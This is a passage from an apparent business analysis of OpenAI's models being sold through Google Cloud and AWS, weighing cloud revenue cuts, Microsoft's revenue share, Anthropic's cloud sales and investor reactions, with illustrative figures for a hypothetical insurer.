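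Each agent has its own AWS identity, separate from those of the insurer's staff. The insurer can let the flood agent read household policies but not life insurance records. AWS records every action, so the insurer can also find out later which agent opened a file. If ten agents shared one identity, the insurer might know only that one of them had opened it.

This service probably grew out of the Stateful Runtime Environment that Amazon and OpenAI announced in February. The April amendment removed the doubt about where the model could run, so AWS was free to run both the agent and the model, as it now does.

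Amazon also lets customers build agents with AgentCore alone, using any developer's model. The insurer would have to assemble more of the software itself, but it could later replace OpenAI's model with Claude. Managed Agents is designed for OpenAI's models, and AWS built it on a version of OpenAI's Agents API that it adapted to its own cloud. An agent built with Managed Agents would probably need a lot of work before it could run on Azure or Google Cloud.

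Managed Agents has also taken much longer to release than the models. OpenAI's models went from limited preview to general availability in about five weeks, while Managed Agents took five months just to reach public preview. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026) announced all three products on the same day, so customers could easily have expected them to progress together. The delay isn't surprising, since a mistake by software that remembers data and acts on it can do more damage than a bad answer.

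Even if Google soon opens the models to everyone, adding them to Antigravity and the Gemini Agent could take longer.

### Google's progress compared with AWS's

AWS took 34 days to move OpenAI's models from limited preview to general availability. At the same pace, Google would have opened them to all customers on 24 November. On 5 December, 45 days after Google's preview began, there was still no clear evidence that it had done so.

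Google Cloud being 11 days slower than AWS wouldn't mean much, because Amazon had been preparing a large joint project with OpenAI since February. The release of GPT-6.2 may also have complicated Google's plans. If Google was about to launch GPT-6 Astra, it might have preferred to wait and launch the cheaper replacement.

How soon Google gets later models will be a better test. AWS put its first OpenAI models through a preview but announced GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra as generally available from the day they appeared on Bedrock. A cloud company can reuse most of its work on billing, security and contracts for the next model. If Google follows the same course, its customers may not have to wait seven weeks after Azure again. If each new model starts in private preview, Google will remain a poor choice for companies that want the latest version.

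### What a customer can't get on every cloud

Apart from the models themselves, the biggest announced difference is Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents. If OpenAI's February promise to Amazon still holds, AWS is the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute it.

OpenAI has a strong financial reason to keep that promise. When the two companies announced their deal, Amazon had yet to pay $35 billion of its investment in OpenAI, and it wouldn't have to pay it if their cloud partnership ended, according to a GeekWire analysis cited in *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*.

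Frontier and Bedrock Managed Agents are separate products, but they are easy to confuse because AWS has a special role in both. A developer uses Managed Agents to build an agent such as the flood-claims assistant, while a company would use Frontier to manage many agents in different departments. The public preview was for Managed Agents, and there is no clear evidence that AWS had begun selling Frontier by December.

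Customers can also get GPT-6 Astra from companies other than the three hyperscalers. Snowflake, a platform for storing and analysing business data, offers it to customers, including inside its own coding agent. Developers can use it through Vercel, which hosts websites and applications. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices from $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI's.

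Some software companies will want OpenAI's models on several clouds because their customers use different ones. Box welcomed the Google deal in October, but it had endorsed Bedrock Managed Agents in April, when its chief technology officer, Ben Kus, called AWS "the cloud we already trust". Box could fairly easily send the same document to GPT-6 Astra on AWS or Google Cloud, but if it built an agent with Managed Agents, it would have to build another version for customers who insist on Google.

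## Why does Google sell a rival's models beside Gemini?

Google probably sells OpenAI's models because its customers can now get them from other clouds. Once AWS and Azure both had GPT-6 Astra, leaving it out of Model Garden would have done OpenAI little harm, and Google might have lost some business. Google says it offers the models because customers want choice. Whether Google gains overall depends largely on how many customers who pick an OpenAI model would otherwise have paid for Gemini, and neither company has published figures that would show this.

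### Google's stated reason

Thomas Kurian has given much the same reason for years. "I think customers want choice," he said in Axios' *Google Cloud CEO on Gemini's value for businesses* (2023), an interview from the month Google released its first Gemini models. The argument suited Google because OpenAI had just been through a leadership crisis, and Google could offer nervous customers a second supplier.

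In October 2026, Kurian used the same argument to explain why Google would sell OpenAI's models. He promised a wide range of models so that businesses could choose the right one for each task, improve quality and cut costs, according to the Korean news article *오픈AI, 구글클라우드에도 공급⋯AI 모델 '멀티클라우드' 경쟁* (최, 2026). In an earlier Reuters interview, he called Google Cloud an open platform that welcomes any model popular with developers, according to Hu.

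Google's behaviour fits these statements. OpenAI's models were popular with developers long before 2026, but Microsoft's exclusivity kept Google from selling them until April. Customer choice explains why customers would welcome the deal, but not why Google would send money to a company that competes with Gemini. Google hasn't publicly set out a business case for doing so.

### Three years of other companies' models

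Google added Meta's Llama 2 and Anthropic's Claude 2 to Model Garden in August 2023, beside PaLM, Gemini's predecessor. Bloomberg's *Google to add AI models from Meta, Anthropic to its cloud platform* described this as an attempt to become a "one-stop shop" for cloud customers. The Decoder's *Google expands cloud AI offering with Meta, Anthropic and PaLM update* explained that cloud companies offer models to gain market share, so it makes sense for them to list as many as possible and to have one that nobody else sells. In 2023, Google's exclusive model was PaLM and Microsoft's was GPT.

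Google has also added models to attract particular groups of buyers. In April 2025 it partnered with Ai2, a non-profit research institute that publishes open models. Google wanted to win more customers in the public sector and in regulated industries such as healthcare and finance, according to *Google Cloud moves deeper into open source AI with Ai2 partnership* (Kahn, 2025).

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models followed later that year. Google Cloud says the larger one nearly matches o4-mini, then one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, on core reasoning benchmarks. It was capable, but few customers would have chosen it over Google's best model for difficult work.

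Selling GPT-6 is a bigger step than offering gpt-oss, which Google could do without OpenAI's permission. Google needed a deal to sell GPT-6, and OpenAI receives part of the money and could presumably withdraw the models when the contract allows. GPT-6 Astra is also good enough to replace Gemini in demanding work.

Claude is a closer precedent, since it is also a closed model near the top of the market. But Google has invested in Anthropic, so it gains as an investor when Claude sells well, and there is no sign that it owns part of OpenAI. OpenAI's ChatGPT also competes with search, Google's largest business. Search and related products brought in $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about half of Alphabet's revenue, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). When Google Cloud sells an OpenAI model, it helps in a small way to fund ChatGPT.

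#### Is Google the only hyperscaler with all three?

Google's claim to be the only hyperscaler with Gemini, Claude and GPT seems right if the others are AWS and Azure, because there is no sign that either sells Gemini. EconoTimes' *Google Cloud Adds Three OpenAI Models in Private Preview* (2026) makes a narrower claim than Google's, describing a preview in which a limited group of customers could compare models from three closed-source developers.

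Oracle also sells Gemini through its own cloud, and its *Generative AI Service Partner* calls Oracle the first hyperscaler other than Google to do so. If Oracle counts as a hyperscaler, Google's claim holds only as long as Oracle doesn't also sell both Claude and OpenAI's frontier models. There is no clear evidence that it does.

Oracle's example also shows that the market has changed since 2023. Microsoft no longer has GPT to itself, and Google lets at least one other cloud company sell Gemini. Exclusivity seems to be worth less to both companies than it was, or at least less than the sales they would lose by keeping it.

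### The business case

Google probably sells OpenAI's models to keep customers and to earn a cut of the sales. Many customers want these models, and some would move work to another cloud to get them. Those who stay keep paying Google for storage, databases and security, whichever model they use.

There is good evidence that Google's customers want OpenAI's models. The Ramp spending data show that OpenAI is popular with businesses in general, which makes demand among Google's customers likely. Mike Leone, the analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, also told Fried that many Google Cloud customers want the models.

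#### Would customers have left?

It is less clear that customers would have left Google to get the models. The insurer from the earlier examples could have kept its claims files on Google Cloud and sent each claim to OpenAI's own API. Google would have missed the model sale but kept the rest of the insurer's business.

The risk is greater with agents. If the insurer built its flood-claims agent with Bedrock Managed Agents, it would have a reason to keep copies on AWS of the files the agent reads, and perhaps to start its next project there. Google would lose future work even if the insurer kept its Google account.

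Lacking OpenAI's frontier models did not obviously hurt Google Cloud's growth. Its growth rate rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2026 to 82% in the second, about twice the rate of Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds, according to CNBC figures relayed by 凤凰网. On 28 October, a week after the OpenAI announcement, Alphabet reported that Google Cloud's revenue had grown 103% in the third quarter, to $30.71 billion. That was more than double the growth rate of either Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud. The quarter ended three weeks before the deal, so the OpenAI preview contributed nothing to that growth.

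Google could still have been losing customers despite these figures. Google Cloud is smaller than its two competitors, which makes high percentage growth easier. It was also short of computing capacity. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said on the results call that Google was working to bring more capacity online to meet demand, according to 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese summary and translation of the call. A company with more demand than it can serve could lose some customers without the loss showing in its revenue.

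Given this growth, Google probably signed the deal to avoid losing work later rather than to rescue a struggling cloud business. It could lose that work because agents are making the choice of model and the choice of cloud harder to separate.

#### What Google earns around the model

Leone expects Google to keep earning from its cloud platform, data services and security whichever model customers choose. Alphabet's management similarly told investors that businesses that use Gemini also buy more computing, storage, databases and security, 网易 reports.

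The same is probably true of businesses that use GPT-6. The insurer's program has to fetch old claims from a database, store its drafts and keep logs, whichever model writes the reply. These services can be profitable, since Google Cloud as a whole turned 36.2% of its revenue into operating profit in the third quarter, up from 23.7% a year earlier.

But only additional spending counts in favour of the deal. The insurer was already paying Google to store ten years of claims files, so Google can't treat that bill as a benefit of selling OpenAI's models unless the insurer would otherwise have moved the files. The new program might add a few thousand dollars a month in database use, which is much less than the headline revenue.

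Google could earn more when customers use OpenAI's models inside its finished products than when it only resells access to them. Kurian described the Gemini Agent as working inside Gmail, Drive and Docs, with the same memory, skills and controls in each. If an employee asks the agent to summarise a contract and GPT-6 Astra writes the summary, Google still sells the agent, and OpenAI supplies one part of it.

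#### The cut, and a case where Google loses

Cloud companies usually take a cut of such sales, but Google's is undisclosed. If Google kept 20% after paying OpenAI and covering the cost of running the model, the insurer's $25,000 monthly spending on GPT-6 Astra would bring Google $5,000 a month.

Spend commitments can turn this gain into a loss. In the earlier example, the insurer was going to fall $3 million short of its $30 million commitment and needed $3 million of OpenAI's models. If it bought them directly from OpenAI, Google would still collect the $3 million shortfall and provide nothing in return. If it bought them through Google and the purchase counted toward the commitment, Google would collect the same $3 million but keep only $600,000, leaving it $2.4 million worse off.

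Google may accept this because it wouldn't keep collecting shortfall payments. A customer that has just paid $3 million for nothing will probably promise less when it renews, or cite the waste to demand a better discount. If it knows it can spend any unused commitment on OpenAI's models, it may promise $30 million again.

### What Gemini could lose

Google probably earns more when a customer uses Gemini instead of GPT-6. It doesn't have to share the revenue from Gemini with another developer, and it has already paid to train the model. Kurian argued in the 2023 interview with Axios that Google benefits from building both the model and the infrastructure it runs on. However, the terms with OpenAI are secret, and Google might receive a fee for computing on top of its share of the revenue from GPT-6.

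Suppose Google would make a profit of $10,000 a month if the insurer used Gemini for its claims and $5,000 if it used GPT-6 Astra. If the insurer built the program on AWS instead, Google would also lose $2,000 of profit on databases and storage. These figures are invented to show what the result depends on. The table leaves out profit that is the same in every case.

| What the insurer would have done without the deal | Google's monthly profit without the deal | With the deal | Change |
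|---|---|---|---|
| Used Gemini | $10,000 | $5,000 | −$5,000 |
| Kept its files on Google Cloud and used OpenAI's own API | $0 | $5,000 | +$5,000 |
| Built the program on AWS | $0 | $7,000 | +$7,000 |

Google breaks even if half of its OpenAI customers would otherwise have used Gemini and the rest would have gone to OpenAI's API. If the rest would have gone to AWS, it breaks even at about 58%. The size of Google's cut matters more than where those other customers would have gone. If Google kept $2,500 instead of $5,000, the break-even point in the OpenAI API case would fall from half to a quarter.

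No published figure shows how many customers would switch from Gemini, but Google's experience with Claude is a rough guide. Google has sold Claude beside its own models since 2023, and business use of Gemini has still grown greatly. Google's API for its own models was handling almost 32 billion tokens a minute in late October 2026, more than four times as many as a year earlier, according to 网易. Gemini might have grown even faster if Google hadn't sold Claude.

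The preview also looks small next to that number. The insurer's 100,000 claims a month come to 2.1 billion tokens, or about four seconds of the API's traffic. If 1,000 businesses of that size all dropped Gemini, the API would lose about an hour's traffic a month. Coding agents use many more tokens than claims processing does, so general availability could have a larger effect. But EconoTimes reported that customers can't use OpenAI's models in production during the preview, and as long as that's the case, Google has little to lose.

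Some customers may also use both OpenAI's models and Gemini. Pogorelec notes that companies will have to test how each model performs on their own tasks and what it costs over time. A company that came for GPT-6 Astra could find that Gemini sorts its incoming claims just as well for less money. Google could not have made that sale if the company had gone to AWS.

#### The shortage of computing power

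The table assumes that Google can serve every customer. When Google is short of capacity, a machine running GPT-6 isn't available for Gemini. Even if the insurer would never have used Gemini, Google may be giving up a more profitable sale, because another customer might have wanted the machine.

The shortage was affecting Gemini in October. Pichai said that, despite limits on computing, customers adopted Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new model, 3.5 times as fast as they had Gemini 3 in its first week on Google's developer platform. Google also expects to use more computing from other companies in the fourth quarter, which will put pressure on its cloud profit margin.

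So Google started hosting another developer's models at a fairly expensive time. That might be one reason it began with selected customers, although cloud companies often launch new services that way. The cost should fall if Google's new data centres catch up with demand.

### Confidence in Gemini, or doubt?

Leone sees the deal as a sign of Google's confidence because, he told Fried, Gemini now has to win customers "with OpenAI sitting right next to it". Google had some grounds for confidence. It released Argon about a week before the deal. A week after the deal, it announced Carbon, a more capable model that then ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index, a combined score from several AI benchmarks. Google has also promised to put OpenAI's models in its own products Antigravity and the Gemini Agent, where it could easily have kept Gemini's advantage.

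The best case against Leone's reading is that Google needed OpenAI's models because too many businesses preferred them, as the Ramp data suggest. If Gemini had been winning most business customers, Google could have left GPT-6 to AWS and Azure and advertised Gemini as the reason to choose Google Cloud. Microsoft did much the same for years with GPT, which customers badly wanted and couldn't get from another cloud.

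Both readings probably overstate Gemini's role in the decision. If Google thinks Gemini is better than GPT-6, it expects to lose few customers by selling both. If it thinks Gemini is worse, it needs GPT-6 to keep customers from leaving. Google has a reason to sign either way, so the deal is weak evidence of what it thinks of Gemini. It had also been selling competitors' models for three years, both when its own models were doing well and when they weren't.

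Leone expects that once every cloud offers the leading models, the advantage will go to the company that best handles customers' data, governance and costs. In that case, Google would gain more from keeping the insurer's files and security controls on its cloud than from having Gemini process every claim.

Google's spending on data centres gives it another reason to sell several developers' models. Alphabet spent a record $51.4 billion on capital investment in the third quarter, $9.1 billion more than its operations brought in, according to *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). It plans to spend $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026 and significantly more in 2027. The data centres will last much longer than any model's lead. If Gemini fell behind for a year, customers using Claude and GPT could still help pay for them.

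How Google treats later OpenAI models would be better evidence of its confidence in Gemini. Leone's reading would look stronger if Google adds GPT-6.2 Astra soon after opening the service to everyone and offers it beside Gemini in Antigravity at no extra charge. If OpenAI's newest models keep arriving months after their release while Gemini's arrive on release day, Google may be less comfortable with the comparison than Leone thinks, though technical work or OpenAI's promises to Microsoft could also cause delays.

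## What does OpenAI gain, and what does it owe the cloud companies?

OpenAI gains access to companies that prefer to buy AI models through Google Cloud, but it probably has to share the revenue from each sale with Google and Microsoft. Whether it comes out ahead depends on how many of those companies would otherwise have bought from OpenAI directly. OpenAI has also promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing from Microsoft and Amazon, far more than early sales through Google are likely to bring in.

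### Reaching companies through their existing cloud

OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, explained the motive in a memo to staff in April 2026, about two weeks before Microsoft gave up its exclusivity. She wrote that the Microsoft partnership had been "foundational to our success" but had "also limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are". For many of them, she said, that was Amazon Bedrock. Quartz quotes the memo and credits CNBC, which had seen it.

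Dresser was writing about Amazon, but the argument applies equally to Google. While only Azure could resell OpenAI's best models, it was hard for OpenAI to win a customer like the insurer, which keeps its files and security controls on Google Cloud.

Dresser also called business demand from the Amazon partnership "frankly staggering", according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). This is weak evidence of extra sales, because she was describing interest in OpenAI's frontier models before AWS customers could get them on 28 April, in a memo meant to encourage her staff.

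Some of the demand had also gone to Azure. For the first three years of the AI boom, cloud customers who wanted OpenAI's latest models went to Microsoft, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026). If those customers now move to Google Cloud, OpenAI will gain users there but lose the same users on Azure.

OpenAI could still profit from that move, because in April Microsoft stopped paying it a share of Azure resales. Unless the unpublished contract includes some other payment, OpenAI gets nothing when an Azure customer spends $100 on GPT-6 Astra. It doesn't pay to run the model for that customer either, but it would probably prefer to receive part of the $100 through Google.

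Selling through a cloud also helps with the shortage of computing. In *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag*, Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, explain that a developer can use the cloud company's machines to serve these customers without signing an expensive multi-year contract. The computing costs more per hour, but the developer doesn't pay for idle machines if sales disappoint.

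### Anthropic as a yardstick

Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing is the best indication of how much a developer can sell through cloud companies. The share of its revenue that came through Amazon's and Google's clouds rose from 11% in 2023 to 47% in 2025, according to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), a Chinese account of what Reuters found in a confidential draft of the filing.

The table combines those shares with annual revenue from the public version of the filing, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). The 2026 share comes from *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (EconoTimes, 2026) and covers cloud marketplaces in general, so it may include Microsoft's marketplace.

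| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Share through clouds | Sales through clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | About $5 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | About $124 million |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | 47% | About $2.2 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | 48% | About $7.8 billion |

Anthropic's direct sales also grew, from about $2.4 billion in all of 2025 to $8.5 billion in the first half of 2026, so there is no obvious sign that the clouds were taking sales Anthropic would have made itself. But demand for Claude was growing so fast that the clouds could have taken some of those sales without direct sales falling.

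The 47% figure depends only slightly on accounting. When a customer spends $100 on Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and treats the cloud company's cut as a marketing cost. OpenAI has told investors and staff that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars, 龙 writes, citing Reuters. Anthropic replies that it follows accounting rules because it is the main party to the sale. If Anthropic subtracted the cuts from its 2025 revenue, the cloud companies' share would fall only to about 43%.

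A more important problem is that OpenAI has a different mix of customers. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses and from developers using its API, while OpenAI earns a larger share of its revenue from consumers, according to Ontiveros and colleagues. Someone who pays for ChatGPT on their phone has no reason to buy it through Google Cloud. If, for example, businesses brought in 40% of OpenAI's revenue and half of that came through clouds, clouds would account for 20% of the total.

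Anthropic has also had years to build up these sales. Its figure for 2023, when it had just started selling through clouds, may be closer to what OpenAI can expect from Google in the first year.

### What is left of a $100 sale

#### Google's cut

Anthropic's payments give a rough idea of Google's undisclosed cut. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about $351 million in 2025, or 16 cents of each dollar customers spent through them.

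The cut may have been much higher in 2026. Anthropic's fees to channel partners, the companies that help sell its models, were $2.7 billion higher in the first half of the year than a year earlier, as Haranas reports in *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO* (2026). If all of that increase went to cloud companies, they took about 35 cents of each dollar. Anthropic didn't itemise the fees, and some may have gone to other partners, so 35 cents is probably near the top of the range.

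The rise may be so large because the clouds take a share of profit instead of sales. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029* (2026) relays a report by The Information that Amazon has received about half of Anthropic's gross profit on sales through its cloud. Gross profit here means the revenue left after Anthropic pays for the computing.

Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models was 38% in 2025 and had reached the mid-60s by May 2026. Half of that margin would be $19 of a $100 sale in 2025 and about $32 in 2026, fairly close to the two figures above. If Google has a similar arrangement with OpenAI, it will get half of the savings whenever OpenAI makes a model cheaper to run without lowering its price.

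#### Microsoft's share

OpenAI also pays Microsoft a reported 20% of its revenue. In February 2026 this included revenue from sales on other clouds, but no source confirms that it still does. It probably does, since Microsoft would have had little reason to exempt those sales just as it allowed OpenAI to sell on any cloud.

It is also unclear whether Microsoft's 20% applies to the full $100 or only to what OpenAI receives after Google's cut. The table shows both cases, with illustrative cuts of $15 and $35.

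| | Google keeps $15 | Google keeps $35 |
|---|---|---|
| The customer pays | $100 | $100 |
| OpenAI has left after Google's cut | $85 | $65 |
| And after paying Microsoft 20% of the full price | $65 | $45 |
| Or after paying Microsoft 20% of what OpenAI receives | $68 | $52 |
| Once OpenAI reaches the cap on payments to Microsoft | $85 | $65 |

The last row also applies now if Microsoft's share doesn't cover sales through Google.

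OpenAI then has to pay to run the model. Assuming that costs $35, in line with the estimate for Anthropic, and Microsoft takes 20% of the full price, OpenAI would keep $30 if Google's cut is $15, or $10 if Google's cut is $35. OpenAI would keep $45 from a direct sale, because only Microsoft would take a share.

On these figures, OpenAI gains with the lower cut if fewer than two thirds of its sales through Google would otherwise have been direct. With the higher cut, the limit is about 22%. After the cap, the limits rise to 77% for the lower cut and 46% for the higher. A customer that leaves Azure for Google counts as a new customer in this calculation, if OpenAI really earns nothing from Microsoft's resales.

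OpenAI therefore has a reason to keep selling directly to large companies that are happy to buy that way. The insurer would be worth more to OpenAI as a direct customer, but the insurer has good reasons to use Google, and OpenAI is better off getting $10 or $30 than losing the sale to Gemini.

#### How far away is the cap?

Reuters couldn't immediately verify the reported $38 billion cap, according to the version of its story in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. It also isn't clear whether the cap includes payments OpenAI made before April.

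Before the April change, OpenAI projected that it would pay more than $13 billion in revenue share over 2026 and 2027, mostly to Microsoft, according to Sacra's *OpenAI 20% Revenue Share to Microsoft*. If the cap counts payments from the start of 2026, OpenAI would still have roughly $25 billion left to pay at the end of 2027. To reach the cap during 2028, as PitchBook expects, it would then need about $125 billion of revenue that year. It would need less if its sales have outgrown the projection or if payments made before 2026 count. Either way, the last row of the table probably doesn't describe OpenAI's first years on Google Cloud.

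### OpenAI as the clouds' customer

Google, Amazon and Microsoft also sell OpenAI the computing it needs to train models and run ChatGPT.

| Company | Date | Amount | What OpenAI gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | July 2025 | Not published | Capacity to run ChatGPT and the API in five countries |
| Microsoft | October 2025 | $250 billion | Azure services |
| Amazon | November 2025 | $38 billion | AWS computing |
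| Amazon | February 2026 | A further $100 billion over eight years | More AWS computing, with 2 gigawatts on Amazon's Trainium chips |

The date of the first Amazon contract comes from Claw Times' *OpenAI Models, Codex, and Managed Agents Launch on Amazon Bedrock*, which cites CNBC. The $100 billion extension comes from AllMind's *OpenAI memo says Microsoft partnership limited its ability to work*, a machine-written summary of the Quartz article. Because both sources are secondhand, the details of these two contracts are less certain than the Azure figure.

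The published amounts total $388 billion. OpenAI gets computing for the money and pays over several years, so this isn't an ordinary debt. But OpenAI must pay even if its sales grow more slowly than it hopes, unless the contracts let it cut back or delay.

OpenAI isn't alone in making such promises. Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing, according to Rijo.

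Microsoft recorded $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, more than it made from Xbox, or from search and advertising, Bishop notes. On 30 June OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion in unpaid bills, according to Prior. That is about three months of bills at the previous year's average rate, so it could just reflect ordinary payment terms.

Microsoft depends on this money too. Foley reports that around the end of 2025, OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion in undelivered cloud orders. That is about $281 billion, slightly more than the October commitment alone.

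#### Amazon's investment

Amazon is investing in OpenAI, which has committed $138 billion to AWS. In February 2026 Amazon expected to pay the last $35 billion of its investment within a few months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS brings OpenAI’s AI models and Codex programming assistant to its cloud* (2026). The full $50 billion would cover a little over a third of OpenAI's commitment.

Deals like this can make growth look stronger than it is, because AWS can report revenue from computing that OpenAI bought with Amazon's own money. But Amazon also gets shares in OpenAI, and OpenAI gets computing that it needs. Both companies benefit if enough outside customers eventually pay for the models. If they don't, Amazon could lose money on its shares and on the data centres it built for OpenAI.

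The Google deal included no announced investment. Google therefore has less to lose than Amazon if OpenAI does badly, and OpenAI would not lose any promised funding from Google by ending the arrangement.

#### Using up commitments

Like a company trying to use up a Google spend commitment, OpenAI has a cloud commitment to meet, but a far larger one of $250 billion to Azure. When GPT-6 Astra processes the insurer's claims on Google's machines, that computing presumably doesn't count towards it. OpenAI would rather serve the insurer on Azure if it has more capacity there than it can use, but Google's machines are useful if it is still short of capacity, as it was in 2025.

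Early sales through Google will cover little of OpenAI's cloud bills. A thousand customers each spending $25,000 a month on GPT-6 Astra, like the insurer, would bring in $300 million a year. With Google's cut at 15%, OpenAI would have $195 million left before serving costs. The $100 billion extension with AWS alone averages $12.5 billion a year. OpenAI would need much larger customers, or a great many developers running Codex all day, for the Google deal to fund a meaningful part of its computing.

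#### Depending on a competitor

Anthropic warns in its filing that relying on a few partners can create conflicts of interest and make computing harder to get. Cloud companies can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, which could affect how they share out scarce capacity and which models they promote, according to 龙.

OpenAI now has the same problem with Google. Google will know how much the insurer spends on GPT-6 Astra and could offer the insurer Gemini at a discount. Google also collects the insurer's money before passing on OpenAI's share. At the end of 2025, Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic, so a billing dispute with either could have delayed a lot of cash.

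Selling through several clouds gives OpenAI some protection. If Google promoted Gemini too aggressively or raised its cut, OpenAI could encourage customers to use AWS instead. That would work better with a company like Box, which already uses several clouds, than with the insurer.

### Revenue and the stock market listing

OpenAI's payments to Microsoft give a rough idea of its revenue. OpenAI projected $13 billion in revenue-share payments over 2026 and 2027. At a 20% share, that implies about $65 billion of revenue over the two years, or slightly less because part of the money goes to other companies. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, including $11.6 billion in the second quarter. OpenAI may well have grown faster than it projected, but the comparison helps explain why it wants more business customers, who account for most of Anthropic's growth.

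Investors have also put a lot of money into OpenAI relative to its revenue. PitchBook (2026) estimated that in mid-2026 OpenAI had 16 cents of annualised revenue for each dollar of capital, compared with 37 cents for Anthropic. If Google provides the machines that serve customers who buy through it, those sales could improve OpenAI's figure without requiring OpenAI to raise money for that hardware.

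This matters more because OpenAI wants to sell shares to the public. In May, Reuters cited a report by The Information that some executives thought a listing could happen by the end of 2026, and that the cap on payments to Microsoft could help OpenAI appeal to investors. By July, SemiAnalysis was mentioning a reported delay until 2027. In October, OpenAI was still aiming for a listing. It was raising money at a $1.4 trillion valuation, well above the $852 billion that Particle News, an automated news service, gives for a February funding round.

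The Google deal gives OpenAI a better answer when investors ask how it will reach businesses that already buy Claude through a cloud. Those investors would want to know how much of that business is new and how much of the money OpenAI keeps, and they would need to check how it counts these sales. If Google keeps $15 of a $100 sale, OpenAI could report the full $100 as revenue, as Anthropic does, or only the $85 it receives. OpenAI has the same amount left either way, but the choice affects how fast it appears to grow.

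#### Have cloud sales added revenue?

OpenAI's experience on AWS should eventually show whether selling through another company's cloud brings in new money. By the Google announcement, AWS customers had been able to buy the models for production use for almost five months, but, as Fried noted, neither OpenAI nor Amazon had published a sales figure.

In an outside estimate from May, Ontiveros and colleagues estimated that at least 80% to 90% of Bedrock's customers used Anthropic's models. OpenAI's frontier models had been on Bedrock for only a month, in limited preview, so the estimate mostly shows how far ahead Anthropic was when OpenAI arrived.

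Microsoft recorded $10 billion from OpenAI in the September quarter, about two thirds more than the quarterly average in the year to June. Part of that money is Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, which would rise if sales on AWS were growing and the share covered them. But the total also includes the computing OpenAI bought from Azure, and Microsoft doesn't publish the split, so OpenAI's spending on Azure could explain most or all of the increase.

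## How did Microsoft, investors and analysts react?

Microsoft doesn't seem to have commented publicly on OpenAI's deal with Google Cloud. Investors and analysts had a better reason to reassess Microsoft in April, when it gave up its exclusivity, and even then its shares fell only slightly in early trading.

### What Microsoft said

Microsoft does not appear to have issued a statement on 21 October, the day of the announcement. Fried's report that morning quotes an outside analyst but nobody from Microsoft. Microsoft reported its quarterly results a week later, and accounts of the earnings call focus on Azure, Copilot and the company's own AI agents. If Satya Nadella or Amy Hood discussed the Google deal, their comments got little attention.

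We can't tell from Microsoft's silence whether it minded the deal. It had already agreed that OpenAI could sell through any cloud, and companies often say nothing about a competitor's product launch.

Nadella seems to have come closest to the subject in a general remark about relying on one supplier. Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that he wanted customers to have a system of several models "versus them being stuck in any one thing". He was promoting Microsoft's own products rather than commenting on OpenAI's choice of clouds.

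### Share prices in April and October

OpenAI and Google announced the deal before US markets opened on 21 October. The Nasdaq index rose 1.1% that day and the S&P 500 rose 0.6%, according to Kiplinger's *Stocks Shoot for the Stars on AI Optimism* (2026). It isn't clear how far Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon shares moved on 21 or 22 October, and the index gains alone don't show whether the deal affected them.

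Even exact prices would be hard to interpret, because investors had a lot of other AI news that week. Shares in SpaceX, which has a large AI business, rose 7.8% on 21 October after the company reported strong results. Elon Musk said SpaceX and Tesla had formed committees to discuss a merger. Kiplinger attributed the rise in the indexes to general optimism about AI.

Meta reported its results after the close. According to *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026), Meta's shares fell because it said its capital spending could reach $145 billion in 2026 and its cash on hand had turned negative. If Alphabet or Amazon fell on 22 October, investors may simply have been worrying about the cost of data centres. All three cloud companies were also due to report the following week.

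The April news affected Microsoft more directly. *Microsoft Loses Exclusive Access To OpenAI Models In Partnership Reset* (Jain, 2026) reported that Microsoft's shares were down more than 1% in early trading on 27 April. The report came out about an hour after the market opened, so it doesn't show whether the shares recovered by the close.

A fall of about 1% is small for a company that has just lost an exclusive right. Microsoft's shares were already doing badly, and were down 13% for the year. Over the previous 12 months they had gained 7%, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 had gained 30%. Jain also quotes two small investors on the trading site Stocktwits, one who called the fall an overreaction and another who thought Microsoft would benefit from depending less on OpenAI.

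#### Had investors already expected the Google deal?

Investors had good reason to expect something like the Google deal, though its timing may have surprised them. Microsoft's April agreement allowed it, Amazon announced plans the next day to host OpenAI's models, and Google already sold Claude.

The deal was also too small to affect Microsoft's share price much, even if nobody had expected it. In the earlier example, 1,000 customers like the insurer would spend $300 million a year on GPT-6 Astra through Google Cloud. If all of them had left Azure, Microsoft would have lost less than 0.1% of its annual revenue. A flat share price on 21 October would therefore be poor evidence that investors had already priced the deal in.

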